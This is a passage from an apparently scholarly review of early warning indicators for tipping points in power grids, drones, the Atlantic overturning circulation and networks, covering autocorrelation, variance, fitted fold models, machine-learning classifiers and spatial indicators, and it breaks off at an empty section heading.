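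The cascade took 24 seconds from the first major loss to separation, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) measures from an earlier point, when the voltage was still a secure 418 kilovolts, and puts the whole collapse at about 78 seconds. Either way, the collapse was over before the two-minute window used for the 1996 data could have filled with new measurements, so a useful warning would have had to come from the preceding hours.

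The increase in voltage variability before the Iberian blackout could be an early warning, since variance is a standard indicator. However, REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, attributes the increase to changes in demand and in the mix of generation as the sun came up. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel considered 28 April a typical spring day, with renewable output following the same pattern as on the days before. Researchers could test the signal by checking whether variance rose just as much on those earlier mornings, when no blackout followed.

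The oscillations are better evidence of lost stability. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that damping was near zero during both. Operators reduced exports to France and switched in 11 transmission lines, which brought damping back to about 6 per cent after the first oscillation and 4 per cent after the second. These values correspond to recovery times of roughly 4 and 20 seconds. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, said in a preliminary note that smaller oscillations persisted until the collapse. Even so, an alarm based on damping would probably have stopped more than ten minutes before the blackout.

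The remedy also contributed to the failure. With more lines carrying less power, the voltage rose, although it stayed within the permitted range at first. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, because it was low during the oscillations. They switch these reactors by hand and could not reconnect enough of them in time. An indicator that correctly measured recovery from one kind of disturbance therefore gave no information about the danger from rising voltage.

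Slowing down may not have preceded the final cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) analyses the cascade as voltage rising to the limits at which protective relays disconnect equipment. When a generator trips, the grid loses some of its ability to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rises and trips the next generator. This positive feedback is strong, but it starts only when the voltage reaches a relay's setting. In the valley picture, the ball can roll back as quickly as ever until it reaches the edge of a cliff.

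Frequency, the usual measurement, might also have been the wrong one, because a record like the one from 1996 could easily have failed to show the initial voltage instability. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that this instability stayed largely within Iberia, while the later frequency disturbances spread across the continent.

No published study seems to have tested whether autocorrelation and variance rose in the hours before the blackout. The damping estimates are the closest substitute. One obstacle is access to data. According to slides from NREL, a US national laboratory, operators have not released their official measurements to researchers, and independent analysts have about two hours of frequency data and some voltage data.

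### Drones with damaged propellers

Machines are easier to test because an experimenter can damage them a little at a time and repeat the trial. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut the tips off the propeller blades of a small four-rotor drone. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and occasionally at 15 per cent in demanding conditions.

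Researchers flew a drone 247 times, for about a minute each time, with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to one propeller. The drone hovered or followed set paths, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They recorded the speed of each rotor, removed slow trends and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds. For the statistical tests, they used the median autocorrelation of each of the four rotors in each flight.

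A reading from a drone with 10 per cent damage exceeded one from an undamaged drone with probability 0.59. At 15 per cent damage, the probability was 0.76. These probabilities are the areas under the ROC curve for telling damaged drones from undamaged ones, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

A single reading only weakly distinguishes damaged drones from undamaged ones. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 9 per cent of readings from drones with 10 per cent damage and 26 per cent from those with 15 per cent damage. These rates are approximate because the real distributions were wider for damaged drones. Readings from a single 0.6-second window would presumably do worse, because each reading here summarises a whole flight.

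Comparing each rotor with its own past would probably make a better monitor from the same data. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor, and pooling it with the three healthy ones dilutes the signal. However, the tests treat four readings from one flight as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

The experiment also tests for damage, not directly for an approaching crash, since all 247 flights ended safely. A cut blade vibrates more, which could change the disturbances and raise the autocorrelation even if the drone recovered just as quickly. Simulations can separate this effect from slower recovery by keeping the disturbances fixed.

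### A pendulum and two rules for windows

Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, did this in September 2026 with a simulated pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. They multiplied the force tipping the pendulum over by a factor d and ran 100 simulations at each value, with the same level of measurement noise throughout:

| Factor d | Median autocorrelation | Average error in angle (radians) | Pendulums that fell |
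|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.74 | 0.0024 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.0028 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.0103 | 0% |
| 3 | – | 0.544 | 98% |

The rise in autocorrelation from 0.74 to 0.83 before failure supports the theory, because the noise did not change. The most useful row is d = 2, where autocorrelation had risen but the pendulum was still balancing almost as accurately as normal. By d = 2.5 the error had quadrupled, so an ordinary performance check would also have detected the problem.

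The same paper gives two rules for choosing windows, which earlier work had mostly set by trial and error. The analyst first picks a cutoff frequency F_m, below which fluctuations count as the controller's normal work. If the sensor takes F_s readings per second, then

D ≤ F_s / (4F_m)

W ≥ 8D

where D is the number of readings in the moving average used for detrending and W is the number used to compute the autocorrelation. With D at its maximum, W covers at least 2/F_m seconds, or two full cycles at the cutoff frequency. For the pendulum, F_s was 100 and F_m was 6.25, which gives D = 4 and W = 32, or about a third of a second.

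With only 32 readings, the standard error of one autocorrelation estimate is about 0.1, as large as the whole rise in the table, so a monitor has to combine many windows. The detrending also removes slow fluctuations, and van Beers and colleagues warn that it can hide low-frequency instabilities. These rules would have to be applied carefully to a power grid, where a single dangerous oscillation can take several seconds.

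Whether the warning signal appears also depends on what the machine is doing. In new flights with a real drone, van Beers and colleagues compared an undamaged propeller with ones that had lost about 15 and 22 per cent of their thrust. While the drone hovered, the autocorrelation was clearly higher than normal with the worse damage but no different from normal with the milder damage. The milder damage showed up only when the drone flew a figure of eight. With the worse damage, the drone crashed in three of five figure-of-eight flights and repeatedly flew out of control in the other two.

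### Why the method needs a healthy baseline

An autocorrelation of 0.79 means little unless the operator knows what is normal for that machine and task. In a second pendulum experiment, van Beers and colleagues made the cart lighter instead of strengthening the tipping force. The normal pendulum had a median autocorrelation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment, apparently because it started in the centre and not slightly to one side. That difference is a third of the rise before failure in the first experiment. If a machine is already close to instability when someone records its baseline, it may fail before the indicator changes noticeably.

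The indicator also doesn't show how close a system is to failure. Its median was 0.79 both when the tipping force was doubled and no pendulums fell, and when the cart weighed 0.2 kilograms and one in 100 fell. With a 0.1-kilogram cart, every pendulum fell, within 0.6 seconds on average. In both experiments, pendulums started to fall before the median got close to 1, the value the theory predicts at the threshold.

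A drone operator can tolerate these limits, because landing for an inspection is easy and a new drone can supply the baseline. Grid operators have a harder task, because they cannot shut the grid down to inspect it. The grid's normal state also changes with the weather, the time of day and every line they switch, so they would need a separate baseline for each set of conditions.

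## Does fitting a model to the data give better warnings?

Rising autocorrelation can show that a drone or a power grid has become less stable, but not how far it is from losing stability. A fitted model can in principle estimate that distance, because it is one of the model's parameters. To fit the model, though, the analyst has to assume what kind of threshold the system is approaching and how it is getting there.

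### Comparing two explanations of one record

The two models that Boettiger and Hastings fitted to each record can themselves provide a warning, if one explains the record much better than the other. In the stable model, the recovery rate r is constant. The other is a fold equation in which the distance to the threshold shrinks steadily:

dx/dt = m(t) − (x − c)² + noise, with m(t) = m₀ − kt

Here c lets the equilibrium take any value, and k is the speed of approach. The analyst then asks how probable each measurement was, given the one before it. If the last deviation from equilibrium was y, the next one, after a delay D, follows a bell curve with

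mean = y · exp(−rD)

variance = s² · [1 − exp(−2rD)]/(2r)

Suppose that s = 1, D = 1 and the deviation goes from 2.0 to 1.8. If r = 1, the expected value was 0.74, and the probability density at 1.8 is 0.16. If r = 0.1, the expected value was 1.81 and the density is 0.42. This pair of measurements is therefore about 2.6 times as likely if recovery is slow. Multiplying the densities of all the pairs gives the likelihood L of the whole record. In the fold model, r changes from one pair to the next as m falls. A computer adjusts each model's parameters until its likelihood is as large as possible, and the score is

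δ = 2 · (ln L_fold − ln L_stable)

The scores were 5.1 for the simulated population, 6.0 for the water fleas and 83.9 for the ice core. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common rule that applies a two-point penalty for each extra parameter, would select the fold model in all three cases. But a stable system can also produce a score of 5 by chance. To find out how often, Boettiger and Hastings refitted both models to all their artificial records and compared the two sets of scores.

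| Record | Detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Detected by likelihood, at 5% false alarms | False alarms with variance, at 90% detection | False alarms with likelihood, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The gain is large in most of these comparisons, although variance did slightly better on the simulated population when the alarm had to catch 90 per cent of transitions. The likelihood method needs no sliding window, and it can handle unevenly spaced measurements because D can differ from pair to pair. Theory also gives a reason to expect an advantage, since the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that comparing likelihoods is the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. The guarantee is only approximate here because the parameters have to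 be estimated first.

The perfect score for the ice core means that 121 points are enough to tell these two models apart, but it doesn't show that the ancient climate followed either of them. Interpolating the ice-core data to space them evenly may also have added to the signal. Neither model describes a stable system whose shocks are getting stronger, and the fold model may be chosen for such a system only because it fits less badly.

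### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known use of a fitted fold goes further and estimates when the threshold will arrive. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, analysed monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. Their index is the temperature of the subpolar gyre minus twice the global average, and their model is

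dx/dt = m(t) − A(x − c)² + noise

where A sets how sharply the curve bends. They assume that m was constant until some year and has fallen in a straight line since. The recovery rate is 2√(A·m), so its square also falls in a straight line, and one can extend that line to zero.

Their first estimator does this with the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window. The best fit used a 55-year window and a decline starting in 1924, and the fitted line reached zero in 2057. Halfway through such a decline, the square of the recovery rate has halved, but the rate itself has fallen by only 29 per cent, so the estimated date depends on measuring a modest change accurately.

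The second estimator maximises the likelihood of the record under the fold model, without a window, and gives a date of 2065. To estimate the uncertainty, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and re-estimated the date from each, which produced a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109.

These figures have changed since the April 2023 preprint, in which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2057 with an interval of 2034 to 2128. The version published that July gave an interval of 2025 to 2095. They later found two coding errors, which they describe in the archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024). One error shifted the likelihood estimate by eight years. The journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025.

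Two other studies reached similar dates with different methods. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used salinity near the Atlantic's southern boundary and put the collapse between 2037 and 2064, with a 59 per cent chance of it happening before 2050. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024), by Panahi, Kong and colleagues, gave a window of 2040 to 2065. The similar dates are weaker evidence of a coming collapse than they appear, since all three methods estimate when a collapse will happen and do much less to test whether it will.

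Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen say that their result holds only if the model is approximately correct. The circulation must have a fold, the temperature index must represent the circulation, the noise must be white and constant, and the circulation must keep approaching the threshold at the same speed. Even then, 2065 is when the circulation would reach the threshold, and a random shock could tip it sooner. They also accept that the collapse might be only partial.

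### The case against the date

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied within two months with a preprint of *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, which *Science Advances* published in 2024. They applied the likelihood method to 1,000 simulations of a linear system with no tipping point, in which the shocks became more correlated over time. The method still gave a tipping date before 2200 in almost every run, and in 19 per cent of runs the date had already passed. The check that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used to show their model fits the data did not reveal the problem.

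They also questioned the straight line. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that the logarithm of carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly, but it would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario where fossil fuel use grows rapidly. The fitted system's initial recovery time is also oddly short, at about four months, whereas the circulation in climate models varies most strongly over 5 to 100 years.

In a second critique, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of a fold directly. They replaced the quadratic equation with a cubic one, which allows a tipping point but does not require one. The cubic fitted the record at least as well, with an AIC 10 points better, and in its best fit the index kept declining smoothly without collapsing. When they simulated 1,000 records from this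 cubic and fitted the fold to them, the predicted collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century.

By Boettiger and Hastings's standard, the AIC difference alone does not measure how strongly the data favour the cubic. One would also want to simulate records from the fold and count how often AIC favours the cubic by 10 points. But the existing simulations already show that the method can produce a mid-century date for a system that isn't going to tip.

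Morr and colleagues found problems even if the fold is right. The published method adds a penalty that discourages small values of A, and the upper end of the interval depends heavily on it:

| Version of the analysis | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Global average subtracted once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
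| No penalty on A, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
| No penalty on A, revised code | – | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian version with a weaker constraint on A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Cubic model | No tipping in the best fit | – |

The second row comes from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's own robustness check, and the other alternatives come from Morr and colleagues. The lower ends of the ranges all fall within this century, so the analysis doesn't rule out an early collapse. But the upper end depends on the analyst's choices, and so does the claim that a collapse this century is likely.

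The interval can also miss the true date too often. When Morr and colleagues simulated a fold with its threshold in 2174, about 15 per cent of the simulated records gave an interval that began and ended no later than the published one. They also report that the temperature index left out part of the correction for grid cell size and included cells covered by sea ice. With both errors fixed, the index no longer passes the original test for raised variance and autocorrelation.

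Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen do not seem to have published a direct reply to either critique. Their 2026 work on mixed measurements is relevant, though, because it shows that a stable component in the data can make a threshold look further away than it is. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) finds several kinds of bias in a simulated circulation. The fold equation describes many variables reasonably well only extremely close to the threshold. Extrapolating one of the best variables gave a date that was too early at first but improved as the threshold approached, while the trend in another was in the wrong direction throughout.

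The critics are right that the record does not support a date. They do not claim that the circulation is safe, and a smooth best fit to a noisy 150-year index would be poor evidence of safety.

### Using what is known about the system

An analyst who doesn't trust a simple fold but cannot write a full model has an option in between. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions: A Generalized Modeling Approach*, specify which processes change each variable but not the equations for those processes. For a single population N,

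dN/dt = G(N) − L(N)

where G is births and L is deaths. Near equilibrium the recovery rate is L′ − G′, the difference between how steeply deaths and births respond to a change in N. If someone counts both the population and the births each year, they can estimate G′ from how births change as the population changes. Deaths follow from the births and the change in population. Lade and Gross assume that deaths are proportional to population, so L′ is simply deaths divided by N.

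For example, suppose a population falls from 100 to 98 while annual births fall from 20 to 19.8. Then G′ is 0.2/2 = 0.1. There were 22 deaths, so L′ is 22/100 = 0.22 and the recovery rate, L′ − G′, is 0.12 per year. Some years later, the population falls from 60 to 58 and births fall from 14 to 13.6. Now G′ is 0.4/2 = 0.2, L′ is 16/60 = 0.27 and the recovery rate is 0.07 per year. This method needs only three or four counts to estimate a recovery rate, while autocorrelation would need a long record. However, counting errors would matter a great deal with differences this small.

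Lade and Gross simulated such a population, and 15 observations were enough to show a clear loss of stability well before the collapse. In a harder test, they applied the method to a simulated fishery with more detailed dynamics than the generalised model. With one measurement a year, the signal was about as clear as the one from variance with much more frequent data, though it may have come too early. Variance computed from the same yearly data rose only during or after the transition. These are single demonstrations and don't provide a false-alarm rate. The method also depends on the assumption about deaths. If a new predator kills a larger share of the population as numbers fall, the estimated recovery rate will be wrong.

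With several variables, a system has several rates, called eigenvalues, and the way they approach zero shows what kind of threshold is near. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, estimate them by predicting all the variables at once from their previous values:

next state = constant + B · (current state) + noise

B is a table of coefficients showing how each variable affects the others. For one variable, B is just the lag-1 autocorrelation. For two, it has two eigenvalues, and taking the logarithm of each and dividing by the time step gives the system's own eigenvalues. If B's eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.4, disturbances decay at rates of 0.11 and 0.92 per step without oscillating. A fold is near when the slower rate approaches zero. If B's eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.8 ± 0.4i, disturbances decay at 0.11 per step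 while oscillating with a period of about 14 steps, and a Hopf bifurcation is near when that decay rate approaches zero. This difference can easily be missed in the variance and autocorrelation of a single series.

Knowing the type of bifurcation helps, but it doesn't show how dangerous the threshold is. In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, small stable oscillations appear, while in a subcritical one the system may jump to a distant state. Lade and Gross point out that eigenvalues can't distinguish the two, because they describe only the linear approximation, which looks the same in both cases. Hobden and colleagues also discuss a singular Hopf bifurcation, in which a fast and a slow eigenvalue merge into a complex pair only very close to the threshold, so the type would become visible late. The number of coefficients to fit also grows with the square of the number of variables, from 4 for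 two variables to 100 for ten.

### Forecasting the threshold from variance

Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits a curve to the variance instead of modelling the system itself. Near many kinds of threshold, the variance V grows with the control parameter u as

V = a · (u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u_c is the threshold. The exponent γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation. The method, TIPMOC, compares this curve with a straight line each time a new value of V arrives. It raises an alarm when the curve has fitted much better three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is its forecast. Masuda ran each system 100 times, with 100 observations at each of up to 50 values of u. A forecast counted as accurate if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value to the threshold:

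| Simulated system | Runs with an alarm | Accurate forecasts, among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested population with a fold | 99% | 91% |
| Two-state system with a fold | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with uneven steps in u and coloured noise | 99% | 32% |
| Predator and prey, Hopf bifurcation | 100% | 21% |
| Growing noise, no threshold | 0% | – |
| Harvested population, no threshold | 0% | – |

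The fifth row shows a clear improvement over Kendall's τ, which averaged higher for the growing noise (0.87) than for the two-state system that really was approaching a fold (0.78). But the variance in that test grew linearly, which is exactly the alternative built into TIPMOC. Noise that grows faster and faster could look much more like an approaching threshold. The forecasts also tend to be least accurate early on, when they would be most useful. In the two-state system, early alarms placed the threshold well short of its true position.

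Masuda did not apply the method to field data, and few field records have 100 observations at each of dozens of known conditions. In *Likelihood estimation of an interpretable early-warning sign of critical transitions*, Papapicco, Smith and Donovan (2026) use likelihood to estimate an indicator rather than to choose between models. They test the indicator on models of ecosystems and ocean circulation, so it is also unclear how well it would work on field records.

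### Learning from simulated transitions

Researchers can train a machine-learning classifier instead of choosing a warning statistic themselves. They simulate many systems, some of which approach a threshold, and label each record with its outcome. A neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, takes in a record and outputs a probability for each label. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the correct labels more probable. The network can then combine features that no one thought to measure, but it has learned them only from the simulations.

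Thomas Bury and colleagues started much of this work in 2021. They trained a network on randomly generated equations with two variables, and it learned to distinguish fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations from records with no transition. They hoped that systems look alike near a threshold, so that a network trained on random equations would also work on real lakes and climates. EWSNet took a similar approach in 2022, but in O'Brien and colleagues' lake data it could barely separate series that led to a transition from those that did not.

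A network's probabilities also depend on how common transitions are in its training data. Suppose that three quarters of the training records approach a transition, and the network gives a new record a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The odds have risen from 3:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of only 3. If 1 in 100 real records approaches a transition, the correct probability is about 3 per cent.

More recent classifiers are trained on data meant to resemble the system they will be used on. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) uses a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation, calibrated to a full climate model. Without noise, and with fresh water added very slowly, the modelled circulation collapses when the inflow passes 0.53 million cubic metres per second. Increasing the inflow faster can also cause collapse, through rate-induced tipping, and noise can cause it when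 neither the amount of inflow nor its rate of increase would be enough. The training data therefore include several routes to collapse, not just a slow approach to a fold. Whether the results apply to the real Atlantic depends on how well the simplified model represents it.

Sevinchan and colleagues instead use in-context learning, a technique best known from language models. Their network adapts to examples supplied with the question, without further training. This could help with unfamiliar systems, but testing the method on a real case like the 1996 blackout cannot show how often it raises false alarms.

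A better way to address the shortage of real examples may be to study a system that tips often. *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2026) uses r/place, an online canvas on which millions of Reddit users drew pictures together one pixel at a time. A transition occurs when one picture rapidly replaces another, and the canvas contained thousands of pictures. The warning system learns from these real transitions, using a combination of several measurements specific to the game. The same measurements might not give warning in a lake or a market.

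## Can patterns across a network reveal what one time series hides?

The r/place canvas, a forest, a power grid and a banking system all have many connected parts. Most indicators need a long record of one variable. In a network, an observer can instead measure many parts, or nodes, once each.

### Why neighbours become alike

Take two linked populations whose deviations from equilibrium follow

dy₁/dt = −r·y₁ + k·(y₂ − y₁) + noise

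dy₂/dt = −r·y₂ + k·(y₁ − y₂) + noise

Here r is the recovery rate each population would have alone, and k is the coupling, or how strongly each pulls the other towards its own level. If the shocks are independent and equally strong, then

correlation between the populations = k/(r + k)

With the coupling fixed at k = 0.25, the correlation rises from 0.20 at r = 1 to 0.71 at r = 0.1, because slower recovery gives a disturbance more time to spread to the neighbour before it fades. Coupling starts to dominate when r falls below k.

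If the parts of a network are similar and only weakly linked, a snapshot of all of them can replace a long record of one. Measuring a hundred forest patches on one day is then much like measuring one patch at a hundred well-separated times, except that conditions have no time to drift between readings. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2024), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, say that a reliable estimate of standard deviation ideally takes 50 or more readings under each set of conditions, which are often impractical to collect over time.

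Two common measures for a snapshot of N nodes with average x̄ are

spatial variance = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(N − 1)

Moran's I = average product of two neighbours' deviations / average squared deviation

Moran's I is high when neighbours deviate from the average in the same direction. Suppose that four patches stand in a row and each is linked to the next:

| | Biomass of the four patches | Spatial variance | Moran's I |
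|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery dominates | 10.5, 8.5, 9.5, 11.5 | 1.7 | −0.20 |
| Coupling dominates | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 6.7 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products for the three pairs of neighbours are 3, −1 and 3, which average 1.67. The average squared deviation is 5, so Moran's I is 0.33. For unrelated values in a row of four, Moran's I would average −0.33 rather than zero, because deviations from a mean must sum to zero. Both measures rise, as expected. But a steady increase in rainfall from one end of the row to the other could produce the same four numbers without any loss of stability.

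### When a snapshot beats a record

Spatial variance fails as a warning signal when coupling is too strong. In the two-population example, the populations' average recovers at rate r, but their difference recovers at r + 2k. Spatial variance depends only on the difference. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the expected spatial variance rises 2.5-fold at k = 0.25 but only 9 per cent at k = 5. With strong coupling, the populations still fluctuate more as r falls, but they do so mostly together, and subtracting their average removes this shared movement.

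Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, mapped out when each approach works. They simulated ten linked points around a ring, all approaching the same fold, and varied two quantities. One was ε, the system's response time divided by the time over which conditions change. The other was the correlation length as a share of the ring. (Correlation length follows the same formula as the recovery length in the yeast experiments.) They ran 5,000 simulations that approached the fold and 5,000 that did not, and computed the area under the ROC curve:

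| | Short correlation length | Correlation length near the system's size |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change (ε well below 0.1) | Both work, spatial better | Only temporal works |
| Faster change (ε from about 0.1 to 1) | Only spatial works | Neither works |
| Very fast change (ε well above 1) | Neither works | Neither works |

This comparison gives the temporal indicators an advantage, because Clarke and colleagues used the best window length for them at each speed, which nobody would know in advance. The spatial indicators also produced fewer false alarms when the simulated system was moving away from the fold.

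Their rough estimates of ε are 1 to 4 for the Amazon and 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation. They suggest using spatial indicators for forests, since distant trees have little influence on one another, but even the lower estimate for the Amazon is at the edge of the range where these indicators worked. Early warnings are probably least reliable for the Atlantic circulation, because it responds slowly and moves as a connected whole. The model is also simpler than either system, with identical points and the same forcing everywhere.

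### Differences between nodes

In most real networks, some nodes have many more links than others, so their normal states differ even when the system is very stable. MacLaren and colleagues simulated four kinds of system, including interacting species, epidemics and gene regulation, on 35 such networks. They counted a signal as successful if it rose more steeply near the threshold than far from it, or if it rose near the threshold after falling earlier. By this standard, the spatial coefficient of variation succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, spatial variance in 54 per cent and Moran's I in 48 per cent. All the simulations included a transition, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for these signals.

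Moran's I sometimes failed because it is a ratio. In some runs its numerator and denominator both rose steeply towards the threshold, and either would have been a good warning, but the ratio fell. Results from regular grids, where most earlier research was done, did not carry over to irregular networks. Skewness, for example, was among the best signals on irregular networks but succeeded in only two of ten conditions on a grid.

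Two papers from August 2026 address this problem. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected spatial variance is the sum of two parts:

expected spatial variance = S + Φ

S is the variance of the nodes' equilibrium states, and Φ comes from random fluctuations around them. Only Φ contains the slowing down. Near the threshold it is approximately

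Φ ≈ s²/(2λ) · (1 − ρ)/(N − 1)

where λ is the recovery rate of the pattern that is losing stability and s is the strength of the noise exciting it. The number ρ measures how evenly the pattern moves the nodes. If it moves them all equally, ρ is 1 and this term vanishes, as it did for the two identical populations. Otherwise Φ grows without limit as λ goes to zero. S stays finite but can rise or fall, so it can hide the warning or imitate one.

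The theory also predicts that skewness, kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) and Moran's I approach limits that depend on the network, so there is no general rule for whether a rise or a fall is the warning. The coefficient of variation usually levels off too, because its numerator and denominator eventually grow together. Its good performance in the earlier simulations is consistent with the theory, because it can grow for a long time before levelling off, and a noisy system may tip before then.

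*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* tests a correction. The researchers average each node's state over the first five conditions, when the system is far from its threshold, and subtract that baseline from all of the node's readings before computing the variance. For a worked example, suppose that weakening links bring the nodes' equilibria closer together, so that each is half as far from the average as before:

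| | Far from threshold | Near threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of equilibrium states (S) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluctuations (Φ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Raw spatial variance | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Variance of shifts from baseline | 0 | 1.0 |
| Baseline-referenced variance | 0.12 | 1.52 |

(The last row includes 0.02 for error in the baseline.) The raw variance falls by more than half as the system approaches the threshold, while the corrected variance rises.

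In simulations on 40 networks, the raw variance steepened significantly in at most 20 per cent of networks when the links were weakening. When corrected with the baseline, the variance steepened significantly in at least 85 per cent of networks in eight of the ten conditions tested, and in 60 per cent in the worst condition. The corrected variance from one snapshot per condition also outperformed the variance of a single node measured up to 200 times per condition.

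These are large improvements, but the correction does not separate slowing down from other changes. In the worked example, about 70 per cent of the rise comes from shifts in the nodes' equilibria, which could happen in a network with no tipping point. If each equilibrium moves in proportion to the change in conditions, the variance of the shifts grows with the square of that change, so it also rises at an increasing rate. The paper controls false alarms against a straight-line trend, which would not rule out this curved rise, and all its simulated systems tip. Its false-alarm rate could therefore be high in a network that is changing without nearing a tipping point.

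Masuda's theory gives another reason to suspect that the shifts matter. Close to the threshold, all the nodes follow the same random fluctuation, so a snapshot of 1,000 nodes contains little more information about the size of the fluctuations than a snapshot of ten. The standard deviation of the spatial variance approaches 1.41 times its average, however many nodes there are. For the variance of 200 independent readings of one node, the ratio is only 0.10. If fluctuations near the threshold were the whole signal, a single snapshot should have performed worse than 200 readings of one node.

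### Finding the part that is weakening

An analyst who repeatedly measures several nodes can also estimate their covariance matrix, which has each node's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the network fluctuates most, and the corresponding eigenvector gives each node's share in that movement.

For example, take two populations with a coupling of 0.1 and equally strong, independent shocks. When both have r = 1, the eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), so they contribute equally. If r falls to 0.1 in one of them, the largest eigenvalue grows 5.3-fold and the eigenvector becomes (0.99, 0.11), with the larger entry belonging to the weakening population. *Early warning signs in social-ecological networks* (2014) found that the covariance matrix can anticipate instability in networks where slowing down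 is hard to recognise. However, the method depends on the shocks being similar, because a healthy node that receives much stronger shocks than the others will also dominate the eigenvector.

Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022), which studies networks whose nodes tip in several stages, used 250 readings of the nodes at each setting. For 100 unrelated nodes, each with a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1, but random matrix theory predicts an estimate of about 2.7 from 250 independent readings. This error shrinks as readings are added, so comparisons are fair only between windows with the same number of readings.

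*Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) found that the covariances in a covariance matrix do worse as warning signals than the variances, even though neighbours become more alike. By the paper's formulas, 100 readings give a variance with an error of 14 per cent, but a covariance between two equally variable nodes with a correlation of 0.2 has an error of 51 per cent. In one four-node chain, the best pair of variances scored 7.8 at separating conditions near the threshold from those far away. Adding the best third entry from the matrix, a covariance, lowered the score to 6.8.

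### Which nodes to watch

Dynamical network biomarkers, which researchers have used in medicine, are groups of nodes that start to fluctuate together while separating from the rest. The method searches for the group with the highest value of

average correlation within the group × standard deviation of the group / average correlation with outside nodes

The index rises from 1 to 8 if the correlation within a group rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the group's standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, and its correlation with other nodes falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024), in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*, object that the index is a rule of thumb that does not account for its own sampling error. Searching for the highest-scoring group makes that error more serious, because even 20 nodes contain 1,140 possible groups of three, and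 the highest score among them will look impressive by chance.

Studies disagree about which nodes to monitor as sentinels, with some favouring nodes with few links and others favouring those that receive the most input. The simulations by MacLaren and colleagues suggest that both can be right, depending on the direction of the transition. Well-connected nodes approach the threshold first when rising stress pushes a network out of its lower state, and poorly connected nodes do when falling stress brings it down from its upper state. In *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020) rank species or regions by the slowest direction of the dynamics rather than by type of node. They estimate this direction from natural fluctuations and responses to small disturbances.

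A node with large fluctuations also has a proportionately large sampling error, so it is not necessarily a good sentinel. Masuda and colleagues show that averaging the variance across several nodes reduces this error, but less so if the nodes are correlated. With 100 readings, the error in the variance is 14 per cent for one node, 10 per cent for the average of two uncorrelated nodes and 13.5 per cent for two with a correlation of 0.9. Nodes become more correlated near the threshold, so extra sentinels add less there. For the baseline-referenced variance, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. A random fifth of them did almost as well as the whole network, and seven rules for choosing nodes more deliberately did about as well as random choice.

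### Networks about to fall apart

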